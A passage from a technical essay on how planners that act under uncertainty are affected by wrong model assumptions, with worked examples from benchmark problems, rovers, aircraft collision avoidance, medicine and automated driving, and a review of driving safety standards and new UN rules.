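Tiger is sensitive because the agent's small net gain is the difference between large gains and large losses. In the repeated version of the problem, the tiger moves behind a random door after each opening, and the discount factor is 0.95. The best plan is to listen until one side has produced two more sounds than the other, then open the door on the side with fewer sounds. The agent then opens the tiger's door 3.0% of the time and earns an average of 6.7 points per opening, before subtracting about 2.7 points for listening. If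 listening is 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the agent assumes, it opens the tiger's door 3.8% of the time. This small increase matters because each extra mistake lowers the agent's score by 110 points, since it loses 100 instead of gaining 10.

Kraske and colleagues measure the loss against the value that the planner expected. As in the freeway range test, part of that loss comes from the harder problem and only part from the wrong model. In Tiger one can separate the two by calculating what an agent that knew its real accuracy would earn:

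| Real accuracy of hearing | Tiger's door opened | Value of the plan made for 85% | Value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.3% | 5.7% | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| 83.5% | 3.8% | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 85% | 3.0% | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| 89.7% | 1.3% | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| 98% | 0.04% | 47.4 | 65.7 |

When the agent hears correctly 83.5% of the time, it earns a quarter less than it expected, but its plan is still the best one, so the wrong model doesn't reduce its reward. At 80.3%, it should wait until it has heard three more sounds from one side than from the other. It earns 16.5 points less than it expected, 9.9 because its hearing is poorer and 6.6 because it doesn't know that.

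The plan made for 85% is the best one for any accuracy between about 83.4% and 96%. An agent that assumes 85% can therefore underestimate its hearing by 11 points without losing reward, but can overestimate it by less than 2 points. These margins depend on where the assumed accuracy lies in that range. An agent that assumed 95% would follow the same plan, but could overestimate its hearing by about 11 points and underestimate it by only about 1.

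The effect on safety depends more consistently on the direction of the error. If the agent's hearing is 98% accurate but the agent underestimates it, the agent waits for a second sound and earns 18 points less than it could. But it opens the tiger's door only 0.04% of the time, compared with 2% under the plan that earns the most. Underestimating the sensor's accuracy lowers reward here but makes the agent safer, while overestimating it by enough reduces both reward and safety.

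These errors are all in the observation model, so they affect every update. An error in the prior can be far less serious. Suppose the tiger is behind the left door 70% of the time, but the agent assumes 50%. The agent still opens the tiger's door in 3.0% of cases and earns 19.4, because it hears the tiger equally well behind either door. It could earn more if it knew the correct odds, but it does as well as it expected to. We can therefore infer little about Tiger's sensitivity to an error in the prior from its sensitivity to a sensor error of 0.0149.

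A policy can also tolerate sensor errors because it hardly uses its sensor. In RockSample(5,5), no permitted sensor error can reduce the policy's value by more than 35%. The rover earns a fixed reward for leaving the grid, whatever it does about the rocks. In a related calculation, only 2 of the 3,840 observation parameters still affected the result after the software had simplified the model. The car that never merges is an extreme example, since no error in its observation model can change its unsafe rate or its success rate of zero.

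Tolerance also differs between versions of the same problem. For a loss of 10%, the permitted error in RockSample rises from 0.28 on a 3×3 grid to 0.74 on a 7×7 grid, then drops to 0.42 on an 8×8 grid. A result from one benchmark may therefore not hold even for a slightly larger version of it.

### A rover that may get stuck

In one of Kraske and colleagues' case studies, good and bad outcomes can be examined separately. A rover can reach its target through a corridor that may contain impassable sand, or by a longer route that is always open. Sand is passable if its grains are either large and smooth or small and angular. The rover measures grain size and texture once each, and each reading is right 99% of the time.

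Kraske and colleagues allowed a loss of 20% and found that the readings could be off by up to 0.2. They then simulated 10,000 runs with the worst sensor in that range. When the sand was passable, the rover took the longer route more often but reached its target just as often. When the sand was impassable, it drove in and got stuck more often.

A simplified version gives exact figures. Driving through passable sand earns 1, the long route earns 0.9, and getting stuck earns 0. All four kinds of sand are equally likely. With accurate probabilities, the policy's value is 0.940. With the worst errors of up to 0.1, Kraske and colleagues report a value of 0.847. The corresponding shares of runs are:

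| Outcome | Sensor as assumed | Worst sensor within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets stuck | 1.0% | 10.3% |
| Takes the long route needlessly | 1.0% | 10.3% |
| Reaches the target | 99.0% | 89.7% |

The two mistakes become equally common, but getting stuck accounts for 90% of the lost value. If only the readings on passable sand got worse, the rover would be slower, but the success rate and the share of stuck rovers would not change.

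The asymmetry is stronger here than in the merging example, where a car that is too pessimistic fails to reach its lane. Here the cautious action also reaches the goal, so the penalty for an unnecessary detour is only 0.1. How much pessimism reduces performance depends heavily on whether the safe alternative still achieves something useful.

The figures above allow the sensor's errors to depend on the rover's earlier readings. If the errors have to stay the same throughout the run, the rover can tolerate slightly more error, with a 10% loss occurring at 0.108 instead of 0.101. The distinction made almost no difference in the three standard problems, where the worst sensor was a consistently poor one.

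Another case study tests the effect of designing for a worse sensor. A factory machine inspects parts, half of which are faulty. One policy is designed for a machine that is right 99% of the time, and the other for a machine that is right 90.2% of the time. When the machine is as accurate as the design assumes, each policy accepts about 1 in 100 faulty parts. For almost every limit on the share of faulty parts accepted, the policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerates more inaccuracy.

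That result covers only the faulty parts accepted. It leaves out the good parts rejected and the time spent on measurements, and a cautious policy usually does worse on both. Suppose a rule accepts a part only after two passing results and rejects it after any failure. If the machine errs 10% of the time, this rule accepts 1% of the faulty parts and rejects 19% of the good ones. With a single measurement, both rates would be 10%.

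Engineers who train robots in simulators often draw quantities such as friction and mass at random for each run, so that the robot does not depend on one exact value. Training a policy to maximize average reward over these runs in effect treats the simulator's distribution as the assumed prior. A policy with memory can learn how slippery the floor is during a run and adjust, but one without memory has to use the same compromise on every floor, and widening the range of friction makes that compromise worse.

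### Aircraft that do not behave as modelled

Collision avoidance in the air has the same two objectives as the lane change. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) describes them as reliably preventing collisions and giving as few alerts as possible. Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose rules engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, grew out of research at Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts that instead computes the rules from a probabilistic model. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) set out this approach for the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*. The computed rules depend on the model's assumptions about pilots, other aircraft and sensors.

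One early, optimistic assumption was that pilots respond to every alert in the same predictable way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer when pilots respond differently in flight, and they extend the method to pilots whose response is uncertain.

An aircraft climbing at 25 feet per second needs four seconds to gain 100 feet, ignoring the time it takes to reach that speed. A system that expects pilots to respond instantly can delay its alert until shortly before the climb must begin, which avoids some unnecessary alerts. But a pilot who takes five seconds to react would then start to climb too late. If the model assumes slower pilots, the system alerts earlier and therefore issues more alerts about aircraft that would have passed safely.

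Bai, Hsu and colleagues (2011), in *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, made much wider assumptions about the other aircraft. Their planner starts from a uniform belief about the situation and assumes that the other aircraft chooses its turns and vertical accelerations uniformly at random. They tested the resulting policies in 15,000 simulated encounters from a model based on nine months of American radar data, in which aircraft do not steer at random.

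Bai and colleagues measure safety by the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also report average vertical speed, which indicates how much the system makes the aircraft manoeuvre.

| System | Risk ratio | Mean vertical speed (ft/s) |
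|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 1 | 4.3 |
| TCAS | 0.061 | 5.1 |
| Vertical manoeuvres only, coarse grid, infrared camera | 0.035 | 28.6 |
| Vertical manoeuvres only, continuous positions, infrared camera | 0.017 | 31.0 |
| Turns and vertical manoeuvres, infrared camera | 0.0007 | 27.9 |
| Turns and vertical manoeuvres, radar | 0.0009 | 26.9 |

With turns allowed, the planner cut the risk about 1,500-fold with the camera and 1,100-fold with radar, despite its unrealistic model of the intruder. A planner with very wide assumptions can therefore still have a very low unsafe rate. However, the aircraft moved up or down more than six times as fast on average as it would have without the system (last column), while TCAS achieved its smaller reduction with hardly any extra movement. Bai and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair because TCAS was not designed to control unmanned aircraft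 automatically.

The smallest risk ratios are based on very few near collisions. If all 15,000 encounters count equally, a ratio of 0.0007 corresponds to at most about ten near collisions with the system, even if every encounter would have ended in one without it. The difference between the camera and the radar could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also cannot show how much the wrong intruder model worsened the planner's performance, because Bai and colleagues did not run a planner that knew how aircraft in the radar-based encounters really behave. Such a planner might have achieved the same safety with much less manoeuvring.

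Comparing the two systems without turns isolates another kind of error, because they have the same flight dynamics, actions and observations, but one divides positions and speeds into a coarse grid. The grid doubled the risk with the camera and almost tripled it with radar. The difference between vertical manoeuvres and turns is harder to interpret, because the planner that can turn has both a more accurate model and more ways to escape.

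Changing the weight on manoeuvres had a larger effect than the grid. Bai and colleagues gave a near collision a penalty of 10,000 and varied the penalty for each step on which the aircraft turned, climbed or descended:

| Penalty per step | Risk ratio | Mean vertical speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 27.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0013 | 25.1 |
| 1 | 0.0022 | 26.9 |
| 2 | 0.097 | 23.9 |
| 5 | 0.248 | 6.3 |

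Doubling the manoeuvring penalty from 1 to 2 made near collisions 44 times as likely but reduced the average vertical speed by only 11%. An encounter lasts about 50 seconds and the system gives a command every six, so manoeuvring throughout incurs the penalty about eight times. Ignoring discounting, this is worthwhile at a penalty of 2 only if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than 0.16 percentage points. At a penalty of 0.1, a reduction of 0.008 points is enough. A planner with very wide assumptions about the intruder can still be dangerous if its designer sets the manoeuvring penalty too high.

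*Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020) replaces fixed probabilities for the intruding aircraft's acceleration with intervals. In one test of its two-dimensional model, the probability of success was only 0.55, which the paper cites as a reason to plan for potentially hostile intruders. Most real intruders also try to avoid a collision, so the figure describes a worst case, not the risk of an ordinary flight.

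### Medicines with risks on both sides

After an organ transplant, patients take drugs that keep the immune system from attacking the new organ. The same drugs can cause diabetes. A doctor cannot observe either risk directly and has to infer both from imperfect tests.

In *Data-Driven Management of Post-Transplant Medications*, Boloori, Saghafian and colleagues model medication management after a transplant as an ambiguous POMDP, Saghafian's model with adjustable pessimism. They used clinical data to compare their policy with current practice and other benchmarks, and report substantial improvements in medical costs and *quality-adjusted life expectancy*, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year.

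That supports planning with several models, but it does not show that pessimism produced the gain over current practice. The policy also uses data systematically and looks ahead, which might have improved treatment even with a single model. Measuring the effect of pessimism would require keeping the set of models fixed and changing only the weight on the worst case.

The transplant problem also has no obviously safe direction in which to err. A planner that overestimates the risk of rejection prescribes more of the drug and causes more diabetes, while one that overestimates the risk of diabetes prescribes less and loses more organs. Both errors are pessimistic, but they lead to opposite treatments. Worst-case planning has to weigh the two harms against each other, so the result depends on how many years of healthy life the designer assigns to each.

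*Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Saghafian, 2023) addresses another difficulty, using data from patients at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Doctors choose treatments partly for reasons missing from the records. If they gave higher doses to patients who looked frail, the data could make the drug seem more harmful than it is. Because it is impossible to tell from the records how much of the apparent harm is real, Saghafian evaluates treatments under a "cloud" of possible causal models. More records of the same kind would not remove this uncertainty, whereas an automated car can usually learn more about drivers by recording more of them.

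Kraske and colleagues' study uses a cancer-screening model to calculate the effect of wrong assumptions about a test's accuracy, but not of a wrong prior. The assumed test misses 20% of early cancers and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. Under these assumptions, the policy yields 98.5 quality-adjusted life years, and it would keep about half of that even with the worst test within the method's limits. Much of the value does not depend on the test, because the policy waits at least four times before testing and most patients stay healthy. The calculation changes the rates of missed cancers and false alarms together, so it does not show which does more damage.

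### Direction, safety and success

Each case below has figures for an unsafe outcome and for either success or what it took to achieve it. All but the aircraft case compare the result under the assumed model with the result when that model is wrong. The aircraft case compares the results of a detailed model and a coarse one.

| Case | Direction of the error | Effect on safety | Effect on success or cost |
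|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Optimistic: hearing is 4.7 points worse than assumed | Tiger's door opened: 3.0% to 5.7% | Treasure found: 97.0% to 94.3% |
| Tiger | Pessimistic: hearing is 4.7 points better than assumed | Tiger's door opened: 3.0% to 1.3% | Treasure found: 97.0% to 98.7% |
| Rover | Optimistic: readings on impassable sand are up to 10 points worse than assumed | Stuck: 1.0% to 10.3% | Target reached: 99.0% to 89.7% |
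| Rover | Needlessly cautious: readings on passable sand are up to 10 points worse than assumed | Stuck: unchanged at 1.0% | Target reached: unchanged at 99.0%; needless detours: 1.0% to 10.3% |
| Aircraft with camera, no turns | Neither: a coarse grid replaces continuous positions | Risk ratio: 0.017 to 0.035 | Mean vertical speed: 31.0 to 28.6 ft/s |

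## The argument for conservative priors in automated driving

In Tiger and in the rover example, optimistic errors made the agent less safe and pessimistic ones did not. Sunberg and Kochenderfer based their advice to choose wide priors on a similar one-sided pattern on the freeway. Spelled out, the argument for that advice has four premises:

1. Nobody can know the distribution of driver behaviour exactly.
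2. Assuming too little variety among drivers costs much.
3. Assuming too much variety costs little.
4. Designers can tell which assumptions are conservative.

The conclusion is that designers should assume more variety than they expect to find.

The reasoning resembles buying insurance. Let π be the probability that drivers vary more than the designer expects. Widening the prior is worthwhile when

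π · (loss from a prior that is too narrow) > (1 − π) · (loss from a prior that is too wide)

If the loss from a narrow prior is ten times the loss from a wide one, widening the prior lowers expected loss when π exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If the two losses are equal, π must exceed 50%. The case for widening the prior therefore depends on the sizes of both losses and on whether the extra width covers the drivers who cause the larger loss.

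### How well designers can know the drivers

The first premise is true but weaker than it looks, because a designer can learn a great deal about drivers without knowing their exact distribution. Suppose engineers record 10,000 drivers and none is reckless. If more than 0.03% of all drivers were reckless, the chance of recording none would be below 5%. At a share of 0.03%, a car that meets 200 drivers a day would meet a reckless one about every 17 days, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would meet 60 a day. The engineers could therefore estimate ordinary behaviour well from the recordings but could not rule out a rare kind of driver that the fleet would meet dozens of times a day.

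Some data also show how drivers behave but not how common each kind of driver is. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018) recruited ten licensed drivers aged 22 to 30 for a driving simulator. Each drove eight times as an aggressive driver and eight times as a conservative one, which gave 160 recorded encounters with a robot car. A planner can learn from these recordings how people drive when asked to be aggressive. But it can't learn how common aggressive drivers are on a road, because the experimenters chose to make half of the encounters aggressive.

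Designers know least about rare behaviour and about how common each type of driver is. Widening every parameter's range by the same factor is a crude response because it also moves probability away from the ordinary drivers whom the data describe well.

### What a narrow prior costs

On the simulated freeway, performance fell when drivers varied more than the planner assumed, although this was partly because the traffic was harder. On a real road, the loss depends on the car's other safety systems. Sunberg and Kochenderfer expect a real vehicle to have a separate low-level system that prevents crashes whatever the planner decides. If that system works, a planner that wrongly predicts that a driver will make room causes an emergency stop more often than a collision.

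In the merging example, an optimistic error was worse than a pessimistic one only when the penalty for an unsafe merge was above 1.5. A system that prevents most collisions by braking hard could bring the average penalty below that level, which would give the designer less reason to widen the prior.

However, Bernhard (2022) warns in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, that abrupt braking interrupts the traffic flow and may provoke rear-end crashes. The penalty for an unsafe merge should therefore include the risk of being hit from behind, even if emergency braking can prevent a collision with the vehicle ahead.

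### What excess caution costs

The premise that assuming too much variety among drivers does little harm is the most doubtful of the four. The freeway range test supports it only for traffic in which all drivers behave nearly alike. In the same study, the naive MDP was so cautious that it never succeeded in more than 80% of runs. Its caution came from its planning method, so the result does not measure the effect of a wide prior, but a prior that made a car equally hesitant would do similar harm.

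A missed lane change can add to the danger elsewhere by lengthening the trip. Suppose a 20-kilometre trip contains five manoeuvres this demanding, and each failure adds a 3-kilometre detour. At a success rate of 80%, the car drives 3 extra kilometres on average, or 15% more, so its risk per kilometre must fall by more than 13% for the whole trip to be safer. Sunberg and Kochenderfer also suggest that some passengers would choose a competitor if a car gained a reputation for arriving five minutes later.

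Caution can also cause crashes directly. In one of Bernhard's examples, an automated car turns left behind another vehicle. The vehicle ahead brakes, the automated car brakes sharply to keep its safe distance, and an oncoming driver who did not expect it to stop there runs into it. Bernhard also cites several studies in which automated cars had a disproportionate share of minor accidents where a human driver rear-ended them.

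The larger share of rear-end crashes in those accident figures does not necessarily mean that automated cars are hit from behind more often. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in four of them. If automated cars have five crashes over the same distance and are also hit from behind in four, the share doubles from 40% to 80% even though the number of rear-end crashes is the same. To show that hesitation causes these crashes, researchers need the number of rear-end crashes per kilometre on comparable roads.

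In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm the decision, and that a sudden surge in these requests caused delays. The same precaution had caused little trouble when requests were rare. Waymo had also made its cars more assertive during 2025, partly because passive driving held up busy traffic. Neither case isolates the effect of a prior, and the change in driving style alone does not show whether the more assertive cars are safer.

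A hesitant car may also fail to learn. In Chen and colleagues' lane-change task, a conservative driver slows when the robot car starts to move over, while an aggressive one may accelerate and refuse to let it in. If the robot car waits, both types keep their speed and it learns nothing about either. Probing is no simple remedy, because participants felt unsafe when the robot car moved over at very close range. Chen and colleagues therefore reward the planner for an action in proportion to

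(expected change in belief) × (how likely a careful human expert is to take that action)

A close cut-in may be very informative, but the expert would rarely do it, so it earns almost no bonus. In simulation, exploring made the robot car more efficient, and weighting the bonus by the expert's choices also made it safer.

Defenders of wide priors have two good replies. The first is that a wide prior need not make a car hesitant for long, because the belief narrows as the car observes each driver, though this works only for traits that show before the merge. The second is that a few minor crashes may be acceptable if they avoid a severe one. Bernhard argues for trading some safety for efficiency only in dense traffic below 50 kilometres per hour, where crashes are less severe. Several of the freeway examples use a speed of 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), at which a car has 4.7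 times as much kinetic energy as at 50 kilometres per hour.

### Which drivers are the dangerous ones

Designers can follow the advice only if they know which drivers to add. "Aggressive" is not specific enough, because it combines traits that can have opposite effects.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second and moves in front of a driver who arrives at their own desired speed. Only the driver's desired speed and desired time gap vary, and the other parameters keep their normal values. The freeway study's car-following formula then gives the distance below which the driver brakes hard enough to count as unsafe:

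| Driver | Time gap of 1.0 s | Time gap of 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (27.8 m/s) | 31 m | 48 m |
| Fast (38.9 m/s) | 120 m | 143 m |

The driver who needs the most room drives fast and wants a long time gap. A designer who models drivers on a single scale from timid to aggressive will leave out this driver, even if the scale is extended in both directions, because fast drivers on that scale have short time gaps.

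If the four driver types are equally common, merging 130 metres ahead of a random driver is unsafe 25% of the time. A planner that assumes every driver is either timid (slow, with a long time gap) or aggressive (fast, with a short one) predicts no unsafe merges at that distance. At 40 metres, 75% of merges are unsafe, but the same planner predicts 100%. The wrong assumption therefore makes the planner underestimate the risk at 130 metres and overestimate it at 40.

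Once the car has measured the driver's speed, drivers with longer time gaps brake harder, so adding impatient tailgaters to the prior would make the planner more willing to merge. This follows from counting hard braking as the unsafe event. If the unsafe event were a collision, tailgaters might well be the more dangerous group, because they have less time to react. The formula assumes every driver reacts instantly, so it cannot be used to determine which group is more likely to collide.

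The ranking also depends on drivers not accelerating to close the gap. Suppose the automated car moves in 22 metres ahead of a driver, with both travelling at 25 metres per second. A fully timid driver brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared, and a fully aggressive one at only 0.9. But if the aggressive driver first accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for the 1.5 seconds of the lane change, as some of Chen and colleagues' aggressive drivers might, the gap shrinks to about 20 metres and the driver is closing at 3 metres per second. The same formula then gives a deceleration of 9.0 metres per second squared, more than the 8.0 that the simulated cars can achieve.

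A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by making assumptions about physical quantities instead of temperaments. For example, if the car ahead can brake harder, the car behind never needs less distance. Safety rules for automated driving often use such quantities.

### Sampling the dangerous part of a wide prior

Including a type of driver in the prior does not affect a decision if the planner never simulates that type. If a nearby car has a 1% chance of cutting in and the planner samples 20 possible futures, there is an 82% chance that none of them includes the cut-in. Widening the prior over other traits can make this worse, because the planner then uses more of its simulations on unrealistic drivers.

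*Importance sampling* addresses this by drawing dangerous futures more often than their probability warrants and giving each one less weight. Each sample has weight *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability the planner assigns to a behaviour and *q* is how often it draws that behaviour. Drawing the cut-in 20% of the time lowers the chance of missing it from 82% to about 1%. Each sampled cut-in then has weight 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, so on average the planner still treats it as a 1% risk.

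Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *BoT-Drive*, use this method in a city-driving planner also known as Hi-Drive. The planner infers each driver's intention, such as keeping or changing lanes, and their driving style. It first searches over its own manoeuvres and then refines the exact path in four steps:

1. It draws a set of possible futures, with extra emphasis on intentions that matter for safety or efficiency.
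2. It generates a candidate path for each future.
3. It tests every candidate in all the futures and multiplies each result by the *p*/*q* weights of all the drivers involved.
4. It carries out the path with the best weighted average.

Drawing a rare cut-in thus helps twice. The planner sees the danger, and it also obtains a candidate path that suits it.

Jin and colleagues tested versions of the planner on 100 traffic scenes of 40 seconds each, which automated vehicles had recorded in Shanghai:

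| Version | Collisions | Goals missed | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely future | 2.0% | 0.0% | 42.75 s |
| Many futures, no importance sampling | 1.0% | 0.1% | 41.39 s |
| Full planner | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.44 s |

Planning for several possible futures made the car both safer and faster than planning for only the most likely one. Importance sampling then removed the remaining collisions and added only 0.05 seconds. This supports the premise that ignoring the variety of possible futures hurts performance, and it suggests that a planner can account for rare dangers with little delay.

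The sample is small, though. A rate such as 0.1% from 100 scenes implies that each scene was run several times, and all the collisions in the 1% row could come from one difficult scene. The test also compares ways of using a belief, and the weights would carry over any error in the prior. If the prior put the chance of a cut-in at 1% and the true chance were 10%, the planner would sample the cut-in but still weight it as a 1% risk. Jin and colleagues' formula weights intentions but not driving styles, so widening the prior over styles would produce no extra samples of the dangerous ones.

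In a second test, on 272 complex scenes from nuPlan, a large set of recorded traffic, the full planner collided in 12 scenes (4.41%). Eight of these collisions were caused by simulated pedestrians who did not react to the car, so no prior over drivers' temperaments would have prevented them. Without them, the collision rate was 1.47%, or four scenes.

### Fitting the prior to traffic data

The most direct alternative to a deliberately wide prior is to measure how drivers behave and base the prior on the results. The measurements have to be grouped by driver. Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that an engineer who pooled the data from all drivers and fitted a model of how positions and speeds change would end up with the naive MDP, which never infers which drivers are patient.

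A fitted prior is also only as broad as the sample. A designer can protect against this by mixing in a small wide component:

p(θ) = 0.95 · (fitted density) + 0.05 · (wide density)

If the fitted density is right, the true density is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times the assumed one. By the density-ratio bound, the true unsafe rate can then exceed the planner's forecast by at most about 5%. Doubling the range of all eight driver parameters allowed the true rate to be up to 256 times the forecast if the parameters were independent.

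The mixture also limits the damage if the fitted prior is too narrow. Suppose the fitted prior covers time gaps from 1.3 to 1.7 seconds, the wide one covers 0.5 to 2.5, and real drivers range from 1.0 to 2.0. The fitted prior alone would give zero density to a driver with a gap of 1.1 seconds, and no number of observations could correct that. The mixture gives this driver a density 40 times too low, which two observations would outweigh if each favoured the correct value by a factor of eight.

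As before, the protection depends on sampling. In 1,000 simulations, the planner would draw any given driver from the wide component only about 50 times, and a planner with 20 samples would often never draw from it.

### Planning under a limit on risk

A penalty weight such as λ is hard to interpret, because nobody can read the resulting unsafe rate from it. Bernhard replaces it with a limit that a person can state directly. The planner surrounds the car with a *safety envelope*, a region that other vehicles should not enter, and seeks the most efficient plan that satisfies

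expected share of time with the envelope violated ≤ chosen limit

Human drivers inspired this measure, since they also come closer than the strict safe distance in dense traffic. The limit could therefore be close to the share of time that careful drivers spend within that distance.

To predict other drivers, Bernhard divides a space of possible behaviours into parts, each of which is one hypothesis. For example, a designer might divide time gaps from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds into four hypotheses, each half a second wide. Every driver in that range, however unusual, then belongs to one of them. The planner assigns probabilities to the hypotheses and prioritises outcomes that are bad for the car in its search, rather than relying on chance to produce them. Bernhard reports that this planner outperformed earlier interactive planners in simulated dense traffic when the details of other drivers' behaviour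 were uncertain.

Dividing the parameter space takes more computation as the number of parameters grows. Splitting each of two parameters into four parts gives 16 hypotheses per driver, and ten drivers then have about a trillion possible combinations. A coarser division takes less computation but puts quite different drivers in the same part.

A limit on risk doesn't remove the need for a good prior, because the planner has to predict the risk. In the merging example, suppose the car may cause an unsafe event in at most 5% of runs:

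| Rule | Assumed cooperative share | Success rate | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60% (correct) | 54% | 8% |
| Limit of 5% on average | 60% (correct) | 34% | 5% |
| Limit of 5% on average | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| Limit of 5% for each driver type | Any below about 97% | 13.5% | 2% |

With the correct prior, the car meets the 5% limit by merging in only 62.5% of the runs in which the driver slows. If the assumed share is 98%, the car's forecast for always merging is already below 5%, so the limit has no effect.

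The last row applies the limit to each type separately. An aggressive driver slows 20% of the time, so the car may merge only a quarter of the times a driver slows. Whether the car meets the limit no longer depends on the assumed share, but the success rate falls by three-quarters. This rule, too, requires a list of types that covers every real driver.

### Fixed assumptions about other road users

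Some safety models use no probabilities. They assume that other road users stay within stated limits and require the car to be safe whenever they do. Researchers at the company Mobileye proposed the best-known example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in 2017. Its minimum distance behind another car is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − u² / (2·B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front. The car in front may suddenly brake at up to *B*. The car behind may still be accelerating at up to *a* during its response time ρ, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The first three terms are the distance that the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance that the car in front travels before it stops.

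Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, and *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The required distance is 103 metres. It drops to 84 metres if the designer assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared. A normal driver in the freeway simulation aims for only 47 metres at that speed, so other drivers would readily move into the gap left by a car that kept either distance.

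This is worst-case planning over a fixed range. The formula gives the same distance whether a driver brakes at 8 once a year or once an hour. Its great advantage here is that the designer knows which direction is conservative for every quantity, since a higher *B*, a longer ρ or a lower *b* never reduces the distance. The drawback, which Bernhard finds in safety envelopes generally, is that the formula does not adapt to how other drivers behave and so sacrifices efficiency in dense traffic. Engineers can choose milder values from recordings of human driving, but Bernhard notes that this weakens the guarantee.

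IEEE 2846, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, generalizes this approach. For a set of common driving situations, it lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include, such as how hard a vehicle ahead might brake. Developers and regulators choose the numerical values, so two companies can follow the standard and still make quite different assumptions about how other drivers behave.

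UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, does set a value. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane, and it requires them to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is longer than

(relative speed) / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The formula allows 0.35 seconds of delay followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a relative speed of 10 metres per second, this gives a limit of about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. The requirement does not cover drivers who cut in later than this, however common they are.

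The European Union's approval rules for automated driving systems, available on EUR-Lex, set parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities must use.

### The new United Nations rules

The newest international rules depend less on fixed values. In June 2026, a UN vehicle-standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), their central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

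According to the official meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts would have authorities check this more through the manufacturer's safety management, its *safety case* and monitoring on the road than through strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. A manufacturer whose planner uses a prior over driver behaviour would therefore have good reason to defend that prior in its safety case.

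The draft rules also address the disruption that hesitation can cause. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an April 2026 British proposal for guidance on the draft's paragraph about unreasonable disruption to traffic. The guidance would clarify that normal interaction is allowed even when other road users have to adapt their speed, for example when an automated car joins from a slip road or waits to turn across traffic. Under such a rule, a manufacturer cannot assume that stopping has no consequences, but it doesn't have to avoid every manoeuvre that makes someone else slow down.

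The rules exist in two legal forms, and neither automatically applies everywhere:

| Instrument | Agreement | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | 1958 | Not yet in force; countries can object until the end of January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | 1998 | Approved; each country decides how to bring it into national law |

The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the first regulation on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months, and it enters into force on the date of adoption for parties that have not opted out. The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement. According to the American road-safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026), each party to that agreement is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of such a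 regulation, and must give notice if it decides it cannot. The text may soon change, since GlobalAutoRegs lists a plan for at least two rounds of amendments.

### When the argument holds

A wider prior is well justified when the added values describe drivers who may exist and whom the planner could not otherwise predict. For example, a designer who has recorded only Sunday traffic and believes that time gaps run from 1.3 to 1.7 seconds should include shorter and longer gaps. Widening eight parameter ranges at once is much harder to justify, because it mostly adds combinations that nobody has observed.

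The car also needs time to learn and somewhere to go while it does. On a freeway with a later exit, a car can follow a driver for several seconds to narrow its belief, and giving up the lane change only means a short detour. At a junction with a queue behind it, the same hesitation blocks traffic and may cause a crash. If the other driver's informative reaction comes only after the car begins to merge, waiting doesn't narrow the belief, and the drawbacks of the wider prior persist.

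The planner has to simulate dangerous drivers often enough that they affect its choice, and the designer has to know which parameter values make a driver dangerous. Assuming that the car ahead can brake harder is always more cautious. For a desired time gap or a general level of aggressiveness, the designer should first compute which values lead to unsafe events in the planned manoeuvre, then check that the same values do so when drivers accelerate to keep another car out of a gap.

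Where these conditions fail, a fitted prior mixed with a low-weight wide prior is usually better than a wide prior alone. The car can then drive normally among ordinary drivers and still recognise an unusual one. A confidence-aware planner, which gives its forecasts less weight after a driver deviates from them, can add protection against behaviour that no parameter values describe, if the deviation occurs before the car has committed to a manoeuvre.
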